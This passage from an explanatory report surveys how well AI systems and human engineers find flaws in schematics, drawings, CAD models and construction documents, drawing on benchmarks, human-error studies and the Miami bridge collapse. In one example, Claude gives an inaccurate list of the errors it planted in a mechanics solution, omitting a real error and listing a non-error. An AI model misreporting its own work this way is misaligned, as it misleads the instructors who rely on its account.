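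Another agent reconciles the reviews. It treats findings that several copies share as more reliable, and rechecks those that only one copy made or that contradict each other. A final agent combines errors with a common cause, so that two swapped pins produce one comment instead of several. Reviewing a ten-page schematic usually takes less than 20 minutes. Dumont adds in *Under the hood* that DRCY now decides what to investigate as it goes, instead of following a fixed sequence. DRCY doesn't review the board's layout.

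The paper reports neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. AllSpice's *How hardware engineering teams evaluate DRCY* gives some figures from a two-week trial at an unnamed American defence electronics company. DRCY flagged 26 issues, including four real flaws that the company's engineers had let through. AllSpice also reports that DRCY found every error the engineers had planted, but doesn't say how many there were. One engineer quoted there says only that it caught "a lot of" them in a first schematic.

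AllSpice does not explain whether the other 22 issues were planted errors, known problems or false alarms, so readers can't calculate either error rate. The account also comes from the company that sells DRCY. Still, the four real flaws are evidence that DRCY can find things trained engineers overlook. DRCY also made mistakes. It sometimes misread a datasheet or fetched the wrong version, and it raised false alarms about components that the engineers had deliberately left off some versions of a board.

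### What repeated reviews can fix

Mahmud's results give some reason to doubt the value of DRCY's repeated reviews. Mahmud had three models answer five times for each module, with some randomness, and took the majority verdict. Majority voting did not improve any model's accuracy and lowered one model's by 1.3 points. GPT-5.4's majority verdict was wrong for 38 modules, and for 28 of those all five answers were wrong. A model that has misunderstood a Verilog rule will usually misapply it every time.

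DRCY's task is different because a group of components can have dozens of pins, and an agent may overlook one by chance. If each review had a 60% chance of noticing a swapped pin, and the reviews were independent, at least one of three reviews would notice it 94% of the time. DRCY also rechecks the evidence when its reviews disagree, whereas Mahmud only counted votes.

Repeating a review can't correct an error that all the reviews share. Every copy of DRCY's review agent works from the same datasheet summary, as does the agent that reconciles their reviews. If that summary lists the pins in the wrong order, they may all reject a correct connection or pass a bad one. Dumont and colleagues do not compare one review with several, so it is unclear how much the repetition helps.

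### From one connection to a whole board

*PCB-QA* (Srinivasan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models understand existing circuit boards. It used 480 yes-or-no questions about eight open-source designs, ranging from a fan controller with 25 components to a farming robot with 262. The questions covered connections, datasheets, and simulated voltages and currents.

Accuracy varied widely with the file format. When tested on a quarter of the questions, GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, answered 43% correctly from a PDF of the schematic, 55% from the design program's own text files and 88% from a simplified text version. The published scores imply that the right answer was "yes" nearly two-thirds of the time, so always answering "yes" would have scored higher than the model did with either of the first two formats. The simplified version also included simulation results that the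 other formats lacked, so its clearer layout explains only part of the improvement.

With the simplified version, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, answered 93% of all 480 questions correctly. The models did worst on questions about datasheets, which are essential to a design review. A review is harder than this test because nobody tells the reviewer where to look, whereas a question such as whether a certain chip connects to ground already identifies one connection among hundreds.

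Qiu, Xiao and Pan (2026), in *HWE-Bench*, show how far performance can fall on a whole board, although they tested design rather than review. Six models, most of which now have stronger successors, had to produce schematics for 300 real projects from written requirements and datasheets. On average, they passed 72% of the checks on connections and 59% of the checks in simulation. But the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, got only 8% of whole designs right. (The paper claims at one point that most models did better in simulation than on connections, but its tables show the opposite for all six.)

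A reviewer's small error rates add up in the same way. If it judges each group of components correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only a 36% chance of judging all 20 groups on a board correctly. Qiu and colleagues found that models handled pins with familiar names well but often made mistakes when a pin could serve several functions or a chip needed several ground connections. An AI reviewer may have the same weaknesses, so an engineer should check those pins first.

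### Setting up an AI reviewer

A good review request covers one module or one group of components. In the cryptographic chip study, reviewers given a single part found flaws that they often missed when given the whole design. Somebody still has to assign a review of the connections between groups, because a 3.3-volt output and a 1.8-volt input can each look fine in their own group but conflict when connected. *LLM-Driven, Datasheet-Aware Automated Hardware Compatibility Verification for Early-Stage, Pre-Schematic Embedded System Design* (2026) describes a system that looks for such conflicts before anyone draws a schematic, by comparing devices' power, data and environmental requirements. A detailed review of the connections should wait until the schematic is complete. AllSpice's *DRCY AI Design Review* advises against using DRCY on partial designs.

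The reviewer also needs the right context. If the specification states when each output must change and how the circuit resets, the reviewer is less likely to invent requirements. For a board, the engineer should supply the connections as text, the datasheet for the exact version of each chip, and a list of components left off on purpose.

For the 3.3-volt regulator described earlier, the form should require the reviewer to give the reference voltage and the datasheet page it comes from, calculate the output from the two resistors, compare that with the specification, and only then give a verdict. An engineer can check each step in a minute or two. If the generator has swapped the resistors, the calculation will give 1.05 volts, and the engineer will see what is wrong. Mahmud's instructions also include two sensible requests: to judge the design without repairing it, and not to assume that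 code works because its syntax is valid.

Ordinary software should do whatever it can do reliably. King and colleagues run an electrical rule check first, so their AI reviewer doesn't have to look for short circuits. Software can also prevent some errors. In *Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors* (2026), a language model wrote 150 files for a circuit simulator, and only 47% ran. In 23 of the 79 failures, the file used a sub-circuit it didn't define. The researchers' own system prevents that error, and 89% of its files ran.

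A single check can also be split between a language model and a fixed program. *An LLM-Orchestrated Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Verifying Diagnostic Signal Reachability in Electronic Systems* (2026) describes a method for finding which signals on a board the built-in diagnostics can monitor. The model works out what each pin does, and the program then traces the connections and decides whether each signal is monitored. The method passed none of the 52 unmonitored signals as monitored, although with so few cases the true missed-flaw rate could be as high as 5.8%. In a smaller comparison of several language models, the weaker ones recognised fewer of the monitored signals, which created extra work for the engineers, but none caused an unmonitored signal to pass.

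Finally, the company should record every alarm and whether it was real, because engineers will probably stop reading the alarms if too many are false. With DRCY, an engineer can mark a finding as wrong and give a reason, which then carries over to later reviews. This saves time, but one mistaken dismissal could hide the same flaw on the next board, so a second engineer should occasionally check the dismissals.

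To estimate how many flaws the reviewer misses, the company needs to test it on designs with known flaws, preferably real ones from its own past projects, because a record of alarms doesn't include the misses. It should repeat the test whenever the prompt or the model changes. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name.

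## AI review of drawings, CAD models and building documents

A drawing of a bracket or a building is harder to review than hardware code or a circuit exported as text, because much of its meaning depends on where the lines are. A line of Verilog names every signal it connects, but a drawing needs thin lines beside the number 40 to show which distance is 40 mm. A program that extracts only the text loses those lines, so the number can no longer be matched to a distance.

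A mechanical drawing also shows the same part from several sides. A round hole appears as a circle in one view and as two dashed lines in another, and the reader has to work out that both are the same hole. Construction drawings add references between sheets. The mark "3/A-501" on a floor plan refers to detail 3 on sheet A-501, which may not exist.

In *AECV-Bench*, Kondratenko, Birhane and colleagues (2026) had ten models count features on 120 floor plans. Gemini 3 Pro, the best overall, counted bedrooms exactly right on 89% of the plans, but doors on only 39% and windows on 34%. The researchers suggest that bedrooms are easier because plans often label them, whereas a door is usually drawn as an arc beside a gap in a wall. Some wrong counts may instead come from the counting rules, under which a double door counted as two doors and sliding closet doors did not count.

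### Following one leader line

Suppose that a drawing shows a slice through an outside wall made of brick, an air gap, rigid insulation and concrete block. A note in the margin reads "rigid insulation", and a thin leader line runs from the note to the insulation. The note and its line form a callout. To check it, a reviewer has to:

1. Read the note.
2. Find the leader line that starts there.
3. Follow the line to its tip without switching to another line where they cross.
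4. Work out what the tip touches, using the pattern that fills that layer and its place in the wall.
5. Compare that layer with the note.

If somebody changes the note to "concrete block" but leaves the line where it was, the words still look plausible because the wall does contain concrete block. Only a reviewer who follows the line will find the error. If the note read "roof tiles" instead, the text alone would make a reviewer suspicious.

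The reviewer also has to find every callout. In *Enginuity* (Kumar, Motiyani and colleagues, 2026), four models had to list the numbered parts on 494 diagrams from US military repair manuals. They found 61% to 87% of the numbers, depending on the model and prompt.

### Planted errors in real construction documents

The most detailed test of this kind of review is *AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, 2026). It has 196 tasks of nine types, based on drawings, specifications and other documents from public construction projects. Experts planted errors by editing the documents' text, for example by changing a callout, breaking a reference to another sheet or swapping a value in a specification.

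The researchers tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's Codex, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code. Both programs let a model run commands, extract text and turn pages into images. They then repeated the tests with parsing tools from the company Nomic, which give the model a drawing's text together with its layout and references. Each model tried each task once per set-up, with partial credit for incomplete answers. The table gives the four models' average score out of 100.

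| Type of task | Tasks | Ordinary tools | With parsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a technical question about a detail | 14 | 46 | 79 |
| Check a detail's title against what it shows | 15 | 63 | 62 |
| Check a callout against what it points to | 14 | 25 | 29 |
| Find references that lead nowhere | 51 | 75 | 72 |
| Find every reference to a given detail | 24 | 71 | 71 |
| Compare the sheet index with the sheets' titles | 14 | 81 | 82 |
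| Find the right file, sheet and detail | 12 | 75 | 94 |
| Find conflicts between specification and drawings | 16 | 39 | 59 |
| Review a submittal | 36 | 13 | 19 |

Mankodiya and colleagues looked more closely at the 14 callout tasks. Two contained errors that a reader could catch from the text, and the models scored 100% on those. Ten required the reader to follow a line. The models scored 5% on those, and the few successes came from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The callouts in the other two tasks were correct.

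Two tasks are too few to show that models nearly always catch textual errors. The 100% figure also can't apply to every model in both set-ups, because Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on all 14 tasks with ordinary tools. The 5% figure is stronger evidence because it covers 40 attempts, but newer models may do better.

The agents could view the drawings by converting pages to images. They did this in 96% of runs in Codex and 32% in Claude Code, but the extra images in Codex didn't lead to better results on the visual tasks. In 77% of all runs, agents used a program that extracts a page's text and discards most of its layout. This works well for searching a specification, but it removes a drawing's leader lines, which connect notes to the parts they describe.

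### What better parsing improved

Parsing helped most when the relevant information was hard to find. It raised the average score by 32 points on technical questions, 21 on conflicts between specifications and drawings, and 19 on finding the right sheet. Once an agent finds the right detail, it can often answer the question because the answer is written there.

Parsing made little difference when the agent had to follow lines or go through every sheet. According to the paper's text, parsing lowered callout scores by 3.6 points, but the published scores show a rise of the same size. Either change is only two attempts out of 56 and could be due to chance. Most of the researchers work for Nomic, so an independent group should repeat the comparison before anyone buys the tools because of it.

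Submittal review was difficult in both set-ups. A submittal is a package, such as the data sheet for a pump, that a contractor sends for approval before ordering or making something. The reviewer checks it against the specification and drawings. The highest score was 23.1 out of 100, by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with parsing.

Mankodiya and colleagues attribute these low scores partly to the agents raising far too many false alarms. Submittal review also requires judgement about which differences matter, so an agent could lose points for an objection that some engineers would share. The paper doesn't separate missed flaws from false alarms, so it is unclear how many real problems the agents found.

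A firm could reasonably start with the tasks that depend mainly on text. With ordinary tools, GPT-5.4 scored 97.6 on comparing the sheet index with the sheets and 84.3 on finding broken references. People find these faults tedious to look for but can confirm each one in a minute by opening the sheet.

### Where reading fails

*LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 377 questions about 107 complete drawings from mechanical engineering, architecture and transportation. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with an average of 52.7% of its answers correct across the three fields. Three AI judges marked the answers, and one essential mistake made a whole answer wrong. A person who rechecked 90 of the answers agreed with 86 of the verdicts.

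The researchers sorted a sample of the errors into four kinds. The examples in the table are invented.

| What went wrong | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model misread text, a number or a symbol | 12.1% | It reads 6 mm as 8 mm |
| It attached the information to the wrong object | 17.2% | It gives the width of the next door along |
| It misunderstood how objects relate | 47.3% | It follows a pipe to the wrong valve |
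| It combined the information wrongly | 23.4% | It finds all the lengths but leaves one out of the total |

Nearly half of the errors concerned relations, such as which things connect, which comes first, or which feature in one view matches a feature in another. Only about one in eight came from misreading the page. A model that transcribes a drawing well can therefore still review it poorly.

Large drawings also pose a practical problem because AI providers may shrink or divide an image before the model processes it. The architectural drawings were typically about 6,800 pixels along their longer side. Li and colleagues tried three ways of showing four of the newer models the drawings in more detail.

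| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The whole drawing only | 36.4% |
| The whole drawing and four fixed, overlapping crops | 49.3% |
| The model picks up to two likely areas and rereads them | 41.4% |
| The model searches for several relevant areas, then rereads up to two | 49.7% |

The fixed crops did almost as well as the search and needed one request to the model instead of three, so they are a sensible first choice. Letting the model pick likely areas lowered accuracy on mechanical drawings from 44.1% to 36.5%, perhaps because it sometimes picked the wrong areas.

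Cropping raised accuracy by 13 points, more than one would expect if it only corrected misread text. A closer view probably also makes it easier to see where a line ends. But about half the answers were still wrong, and a crop can't help when the two things to compare are at opposite ends of the drawing.

### Matching a part to its drawing

A reviewer may also need to decide whether a CAD model shows the part in a drawing. *Blueprint2CAD* (Valverde, Xie-Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI models on this task with about 1,000 pairs of images. Each pair had a front-view drawing of a part and a shaded picture of a CAD model seen from one of six directions. In half the pairs, the CAD model showed a different part.

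The table treats a pair with different parts as a flawed design. A model that guessed would be right half the time.

| AI reviewer | Missed-flaw rate | False-alarm rate | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 36.3% | 29.7% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 27.1% | 39.0% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.8% | 64.4% | 65.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45.9% | 27.2% | 63.5% |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 15.2% | 60.0% | 62.4% |
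| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 1.8% | 91.4% | 53.4% |

Mistral Small missed almost no mismatches because it rejected nearly everything. The other models were also biased towards "yes" or "no", and reasoning changed the direction of the bias more than it improved the verdicts. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 5 to reason step by step, its missed-flaw rate fell to 17.0% but its false-alarm rate rose to 48.5%. Reasoning made no model significantly more accurate. Adding two dimensions to each drawing made Claude Sonnet 5 worse, and it passed 67% of the wrong parts.

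Claude Sonnet 5 recognised 98% of matching parts when the picture showed them from the right but only 46% when it showed them from above. Some of the pictures from above may be hard for an engineer to match too, since a front view doesn't fully determine what a part looks like from above.

In a second test, each model had to choose which of four pictures matched a drawing. Gemini 3.6 Flash was right 69% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Valverde and colleagues suggest that comparing candidates is easier than judging one pair. That may be true, but the drawing and all four pictures in this test also showed the parts from the same direction, which itself makes the task easier.

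They also tested image-recognition models that searched 10,000 parts for the one in a drawing. The best model ranked the right part first 65% of the time with information about which views corresponded, and 43% without it. An engineer with the CAD model can avoid much of this difficulty by having software display it from the same direction as the drawing.

### Checking a drawing against drafting rules

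A drawing can match its part and still be unusable in a workshop. If it shows a hole in a plate without giving the hole's distance from the edge, for example, machinists won't know where to drill. For *MechVQA* (Kou, Shi and colleagues, 2026), experts planted faults in mechanical drawings by removing dimensions, adding redundant notes and putting in wrong sizes or symbols. One set of questions tested whether models could find anomalies, and another tested whether they could judge if drawings were consistent and followed drafting standards.

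| Model | Finding anomalies | Judging consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 78.4% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5 | 71.0% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.9% | 64.0% |
| MechVL, before special training | 62.9% | 49.3% |
| MechVL, after special training | 86.9% | 78.7% |

The researchers trained MechVL, a small model, on the same types of question about other drawings. It did better than all the larger models at finding anomalies, which suggests that a company could train an inexpensive reviewer for its most common faults. But MechVL may have partly learned how these experts plant faults. The drawings came from textbooks, handbooks and design platforms, so the scores may not carry over to a company with its own drafting habits.

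The scores don't separate missed flaws from false alarms, but they fit the pattern in LED-BENCH. Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 97.7% of questions about text and tables correctly but only 58% of those about how one view relates to another. Kou and colleagues recommend using MechVL as an assistant, with rigorous human checks.

### Projecting the model back into a drawing

When an AI system builds a CAD model from a drawing, an ordinary program can do much of the work of comparing the two. Engineers often check a model by projecting it into flat views and comparing them with the original drawing. *DrawScore* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) automates this check. The program projects the model into front, top and right views, with visible and hidden lines. In each view, it measures how much of the drawing's line length has a matching line in the model, and vice versa. It combines the two measurements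 into a score for the view and reports the lowest of the three scores, so an error in one view lowers the result even if the other two are correct.

A more common way to compare two shapes is to divide the volume they share by the volume that at least one of them fills. Suppose that a steel block measures 100 by 60 by 40 mm and should have a slot in its top face, 20 mm long, 6 mm wide and 5 mm deep. An AI system cuts the same slot into the front face instead. The block's volume is 240,000 mm³ and each slot removes 600 mm³, so

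shared volume / combined volume = (240,000 − 1,200) / 240,000 = 99.5%

By DrawScore's method, the wrong part scores about 87%, which looks excellent even though the part is scrap. In the correct top view, the block's outline is 320 mm long and the slot's outline adds 52 mm, so the slot accounts for 14% of the lines. All 52 mm are missing from the AI system's version.

The difference grows as the feature gets smaller. Chen and colleagues show that the effect of a local error on a score is roughly proportional to

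(s / L)ⁿ

where s is the size of the wrong feature, L is the size of the part, and n is 3 for shared volume and 1 for DrawScore. Halving every dimension of the slot cuts its effect on the volume score to an eighth but its effect on DrawScore only to about half.

The researchers applied both measures to 1,188 CAD models from AI agents. Of the 1,007 that scored at least 95% on volume, 190 (18.9%) scored below 95% on DrawScore. Only 10 of the 827 that scored at least 95% on DrawScore fell below 95% on volume. This shows that a model can score well on volume despite errors in small features. The 95% line is arbitrary, so the result doesn't mean that 18.9% of the parts were unusable.

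Choosing among an AI system's drafts proved harder. Qwen3.8-Max made eight CAD models of each of 20 difficult parts, and DrawScore picked the one closest to the input drawing. Average shared volume rose only from 52.4% to 53.4%, while always picking the best draft would have given 71.9%. The drawings in this test were perfect projections of the correct part, stored as exact lines. A scanned drawing would first need to be converted into lines, which could introduce errors.

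Three outside views can leave a complicated interior unclear because its hidden lines overlap. Chen and colleagues propose adding cross-sections but haven't tested them. The comparison also assumes that the drawing is correct. If the drawing puts a slot on the wrong face, a model that copies the mistake will get a perfect score.

### Use on real projects

Much less evidence comes from everyday use than from these benchmarks. *Intelligent Power Grid Design Review via Active Perception-Enabled Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that reviews real power-grid drawings and gives a confidence level for its findings. In one example, it found a relay circuit grounded twice. The researchers report that it found errors more accurately and gave more reliable verdicts than the methods they compared it with, but they call these results preliminary and the test set small.

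*Towards an automated AI-based framework for floor plan compliance checks* (2026) reports that the use of language models to check apartment designs is at an early stage, and that no single system can check designs against every apartment building code. A fixed program such as COMcheck still needs somebody to read the right areas and room types off the plans.

Companies such as Kreo and Togal sell tools that recognise and measure features on drawings. Kondratenko and colleagues point out that vendors rarely test these products with open, standard methods, which makes the vendors' claims hard to compare. They suggest that AI could handle about 90% of the routine reading in some document reviews, but they didn't measure this in their experiments.

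Denver's target is to accept 80% of permit applications in the first round. Reaching it wouldn't show that the review is good, because acceptance also rises when reviewers miss more flaws. A city could measure the quality of the review by testing the tool on old applications, some with flaws and some without. It should count flaws in the text separately from flaws in the drawings, since a tool that finds every missing form may still overlook a door that opens the wrong way.

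## How well human reviewers find flaws

A city that tests an AI tool on old permit applications could give the same applications to its human reviewers and calculate the same error rates for them. Researchers have seldom measured engineers this way. Several of the studies described above used an engineer's verdicts as the answer key, so they could not detect the engineer's mistakes. If the engineer who judged 300 schematics for the PCBSchemaGen study made a mistake, the study would count it as an error by the automatic checker.

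### Engineers and planted mistakes

In *Human Error in Structural Reliability IV* (1985), Stewart and Melchers put several deliberate errors in wind-load calculations for a low building frame and gave the calculations to practising structural engineers to check. They compared the engineers' success at finding errors with the size of each error, its effect on the design and the time spent checking. They concluded that earlier researchers' formulas for predicting this success were too simple. One such formula assumed that each extra hour of checking finds the same share of the remaining errors.

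Their later paper, *Checking Models in Structural Design* (Stewart and Melchers, 1989), covers three kinds of checking: designers checking their own work, another engineer checking it in detail, and an engineer reviewing the design as a whole. Practising engineers provided the data for the last two. The data on self-checking came from undergraduates reassessing their exam answers, which is weak evidence of how professionals recheck their own designs.

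In an MIT experiment described in *Detecting Mistakes in Engineering Models*, Savoie and Frey (2012) counted how many engineers noticed a mistake planted in a model. They asked 54 engineers to improve a system by trying different settings in a model of it, without telling them about the mistake.

Of the 54 engineers, 27 changed one setting at a time and 27 followed a fractional factorial plan, a statistical method that changes several settings at once to learn more from fewer trials. In the eight-trial plan that Savoie and Frey describe, any two trials differ in four of the seven settings. In interviews afterwards, 14 of the engineers who changed one setting at a time identified the mistake, compared with 1 of those who followed the plan. The missed-flaw rates were 48% and 96%. With so few people, the true missed-flaw rate for the one-at-a-time method could be from about 30% to 70%.

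Savoie and Frey suggest that engineers notice a mistake when a result surprises them. An engineer who thickens a wing and changes nothing else expects more drag, and will notice if the model's output shows less. After making four changes at once, the engineer has no clear expectation for the result to contradict. Knowledge of the subject also helped people find the mistake, but how they changed the settings mattered more.

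These engineers were designing rather than reviewing, and people who know they are looking for flaws would probably find more. No group worked with a correct model, so the experiment could not measure how often engineers report flaws that aren't there. The result is still worrying for AI-generated designs. GPT-6 Astra could change about 1,650 values in the stent model, so an engineer who compares the new stent with the old one may be in much the same position as the engineers who followed the plan.

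### Plausible errors survive

In *Simulation of Human Error in Reinforced Concrete Design*, Stewart (1992) shows why some errors go unnoticed more easily than others. He took error rates for simple tasks from surveys and earlier research. People made a mistake about 1.3% of the time when reading a value from a table or doing one step of arithmetic, and 2% of the time when reading a chart. He then simulated an engineer who designed a concrete beam in 11 steps and went back over earlier steps whenever a result looked unreasonable, such as a beam depth more than 50% away from the correct one.

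| Kind of error | Errors per 1,000 designs, before correction | After correction | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 205 | 27 | 87% |
| Reading a chart | 18 | 2 | 88% |
| Reading a value from a table | 50 | 35 | 30% |
| Choosing steel bars from a table | 12 | 12 | 1% |
| All errors | 285 | 76 | 73% |

A misplaced decimal point can make a beam ten times too deep, which anyone would notice, but reading the next row of a table by mistake gives a slightly wrong beam that looks fine. Table-reading errors made up 22% of all errors before the corrections and 62% of those that remained afterwards. Feedback from an automatic checker had a similar effect on AI-generated schematics, where the remaining flaws were mainly ones the checker could not detect.

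The simulation is generous in one respect, since it compares the beam's depth with the correct depth, which a real engineer doesn't know.

*Design of a Human Reliability Assessment model for structural engineering* (De Haan, Terwel and Al-Jibouri, 2014) simulated both self-checking and checking by a supervisor. Without any checking, 78% of the designs for a concrete frame had no errors. Self-checking raised this to 85%, and adding a supervisor raised it to 89%. Of every 100 designs, 15 were still flawed after self-checking, and the supervisor corrected only 4 of them, missing 73%. Yet when the designer was experienced, the supervisor's check cut the estimated chance that the frame would fail from 1.1 to 0.3 in 1,000, because it eliminated almost all the designs with far too little steel.

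The model assumes that people recognise unrealistic results, so it was bound to predict that they find large errors more easily. De Haan and colleagues say that its figures are useful only for comparing one process with another. *Human Error in the Design of a Safety-Critical System* (Shryane, 2003) quotes a finding that estimates of human error from such methods typically vary by a factor of ten or more, both between teams and within them.

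The share of flaws a reviewer misses is a poor measure of safety unless the company also records how serious those flaws were. In a simulation by Stewart and Melchers, *Error Control in Member Design*, two separate checks were often enough to virtually eliminate structural failures caused by human error. In practice, however, a second check can miss a very serious error.

### The Florida International University bridge

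In March 2018, a pedestrian bridge under construction at Florida International University in Miami fell onto the road below. The span was 53 metres long and weighed 950 US tons. One worker and five people in vehicles died, and ten others were injured.

The bridge was a concrete truss, in which sloping and upright members connect the deck to the roof. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the collapse to calculation errors by the designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers. FIGG had underestimated the load on the joint where members 11 and 12 met the deck, and had overestimated the joint's strength.

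The NTSB says that FIGG itself hired another firm, Louis Berger, to independently peer review the design. Louis Berger analysed the completed bridge but not the earlier stages of construction, and the bridge collapsed during one of those stages. The firm did not detect the errors in the joint. According to Global Construction Review, the Florida Department of Transportation had not qualified it to do such reviews. The project therefore had an independent review on record, although nobody had adequately checked the joint that failed.

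Cracks appeared in the concrete three weeks before the collapse and kept growing. Days before the collapse, they were 40 times larger than engineers commonly accept, according to Insurance Journal's *NTSB* (2019). On the morning of the collapse, FIGG's engineer of record, the engineer responsible for the design, discussed the cracks at a meeting and said that they "look more significant in person than on the photographs", according to ENR's *Final Collapse Report Details Miami Bridge Team's Failures*. Another FIGG employee had photographed the cracks, but the engineer of record did not look at the seven photographs before, during or after the meeting.

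The NTSB found that he had failed to recognise what the cracks meant. FIGG also did not get an independent review of its plan to deal with them, which was to tighten steel rods at the damaged end of the bridge. The bridge collapsed immediately after workers had done so.

One collapse isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but it shows two different failures of human review. Louis Berger missed a mistake in the calculations. Later, the joint cracked in a way that a strong enough joint should not have. This was direct evidence that the calculations were wrong, but FIGG's engineer continued to trust them.

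### Trusting the machine too much

*Automation bias* is people's tendency to trust automated systems too much. Someone may accept a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, or overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. An engineer who sees that an AI reviewer approved a circuit board may read the datasheets less carefully, or not at all.

This can cancel the benefit of the AI reviewer. Suppose that an engineer working alone finds 80% of flaws and an AI reviewer finds 70%. If the engineer confirms every real alarm but trusts the rest of the board so much that they find only 30% of the flaws the AI reviewer missed, the two together find

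0.70 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 79%

The company has paid for a second reviewer and finds slightly fewer flaws than before.

There is little evidence from engineering. *Evaluating Student Concept Mastery through Critical Analysis of AI-Generated Engineering Mechanics Solutions* (Rape, 2026) tested 24 students in one course. Each exam had two ordinary problems and two solutions by Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the students to criticise. The prompts to Claude asked for deliberate errors in some of the solutions, and the students did not know how many to expect.

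The students averaged 21.15 out of 25 on the AI solutions and 19.1 on the ordinary problems. The AI version had the lower average on only one of the eight questions, 18 against 21.25, and the instructor judged that this AI solution had fundamental flaws. Each average comes from only about 12 students, so the difference could be due to chance. The scores also include marks for explaining and correcting the errors, so they are not detection rates. The students also knew their task was to criticise the solutions, whereas automation bias matters most when people aren't expecting errors.

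One of the published examples shows how hard it is to prepare such a test. Claude solved a problem about a rigid beam that hangs from two rods and turns on a pin, then listed the errors it had supposedly planted. One is supposed to be a moment equation with the wrong signs, but Claude's correction only reverses every sign, so the two equations are equivalent. The solution also ignores the vertical force at the pin, a real error that the list leaves out. A student who spotted the missing force would be right, but an instructor marking from Claude's list could miss it.

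*Prudent AI Integration in Technical Decision-Making* (Gass and Lucietto, 2026) describes a single installation of two heat pumps in a house, so it can't show how often reviewers find flaws either. An AI tool recommended common wire sizes and breakers. Its advice looked plausible, but it sometimes suggested single-pole breakers, which disconnect only one of the two live wires that supply a 240-volt heat pump. It also didn't mention the need for wiring suited to wet locations, although part of the equipment was outdoors. The designer found these problems by comparing the advice with the electrical code, the equipment labels and the conditions at the house.

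Researchers could measure automation bias by giving engineers the same flawed designs in two versions, one with a "pass" from an AI reviewer and one with no verdict. If the engineers missed more flaws in the version with the "pass", the difference would measure the bias. The test should also include sound designs that the AI has wrongly flagged, because an engineer may accept a wrong objection.

### More designs for the same reviewers

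AI may also leave reviewers with less time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) reports on 802 software developers whose code submissions rose to 2.09 times the baseline. If their reviewers worked the same number of hours as before, each submission would get less than half as much review time on average.

Reviews of building designs already get little time. Crocker and Eatherton (2023) interviewed 22 people at 16 American firms for *State of Internal Design Review Process in Structural Engineering*. Firms that design buildings typically spent about 5% of a project's hours on internal review, and most suggestions for improvement were to allow more time for review or use it better. The sample is small, and most participants probably had links to one university. They were also likely to describe their own firms favourably, which makes their complaints about time more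 believable.

Once AI does some of the drafting, a firm should base review time on the size of the design and the damage a flaw could do, rather than on a percentage of project hours. On a 400-hour project, setting aside 5% for review gives 380 hours for design and 20 for review. If AI cuts the design work to 180 hours and the firm keeps to 5%, the review shrinks to about nine and a half hours, although the building is just as large and complicated.

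The figure of 2.09 does not apply to physical design. A code submission can be a change of a few lines, and a software team can often test it automatically within minutes. Buildings and circuit boards have to wait for permits, parts and factories, so their numbers may rise more slowly even if AI produces drafts quickly. But reviewers face the same basic problem whenever drafts arrive faster than they can read them, and a missed flaw usually costs more to fix in a physical design.

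### Procedures that help

A reviewer should estimate the answer before seeing the generator's. People tend to start from a number they already have and adjust it, so an engineer who reads the AI's result first may judge it too kindly. Suppose that a floor beam spans 6 metres and carries 10 kilonewtons on each metre. The greatest bending moment is

M = wL² / 8 = 10 × 6² / 8 = 45 kilonewton-metres

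where w is the load per metre and L is the span. If the AI's report gives 11, an engineer who has already written down 45 will look for the reason and find that the model has a span of 3 metres. The load and span must come from the specification, not from the AI's model.

Savoie and Frey's results support this method, since their engineers found the mistake far more often when they could predict each result. For *Quick Methods for Finding Errors in Structural Analysis and Design Results*, Hanson (2006) interviewed 35 practising structural engineers to learn how they judge whether results are reasonable, so that universities could teach their methods. Stewart's simulation shows a limit of the method. A rough estimate will not expose a value taken from the wrong row of a table, so someone has to look those values up again.

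Limiting the scope of each review also helps reviewers find flaws. For people, the best evidence is again that the engineers who changed one setting at a time found more flaws. When an AI system revises a design, the reviewer can ask for the changes in small groups, each with its effect on the results. The Florida bridge shows the danger of limiting the scope without having someone check the rest. If one reviewer checks the finished bridge, another has to check it at each stage of construction, and a list of the joints and stages should show who checked each one.

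A firm can measure how often a reviewer misses flaws by planting errors, as Stewart and Melchers did in their experiments. If the firm puts 20 errors into copies of old designs and the reviewer finds 14, the reviewer has missed 30% of them. With so few errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%, so the firm should combine results over several months. It should include small, plausible errors as well as large ones, and some sound designs to check for false alarms. It also needs to keep the altered copies separate from the designs it intends to build.

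Checklists can help reviewers find errors they missed on a first reading. Tawresey (2007), in *Measure Twice, Cut Once*, describes people who found as many errors on a second pass as on the first, and he credits checklists. This is only an anecdote, but it implies that the first pass found no more than half of the errors. A checklist should include the firm's own past mistakes, because its main use is to stop people from repeating them.

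Reviewers need enough time to find flaws, though it is unclear how much is enough. Stewart and Melchers found that the relationship between time and errors found was more complicated than the early formulas described. A firm can work out how much time its own reviewers need by planting errors and recording when they find each one. If they are still finding serious errors when their time runs out, they need longer.

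### What people add

In most of the tests described earlier, the AI reviewers had to check a design against a specification. A human reviewer can also visit the site. In the heat pump project, the designer knew which equipment stood outdoors and added this to the AI tool's instructions. FIGG's engineer noticed in person that the cracks looked worse than in the photographs, although he drew the wrong conclusion from them.

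A person can also question the specification. The steel arm described at the beginning met its specification, but a reviewer who had worked in the workshop might have asked what people would hang on it.

These advantages may not last, because firms could give an AI reviewer photographs of the site and tell it to challenge the specification. The tests so far mostly did neither. Human reviewers also lose these advantages if they don't visit the site or have too little time to review the design. A firm that relies on its reviewers for this knowledge should make the site visit and a conversation with the client part of the review, and ask reviewers to write down what they learned that was not in the documents.

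## Checking designs that no reviewer fully understands

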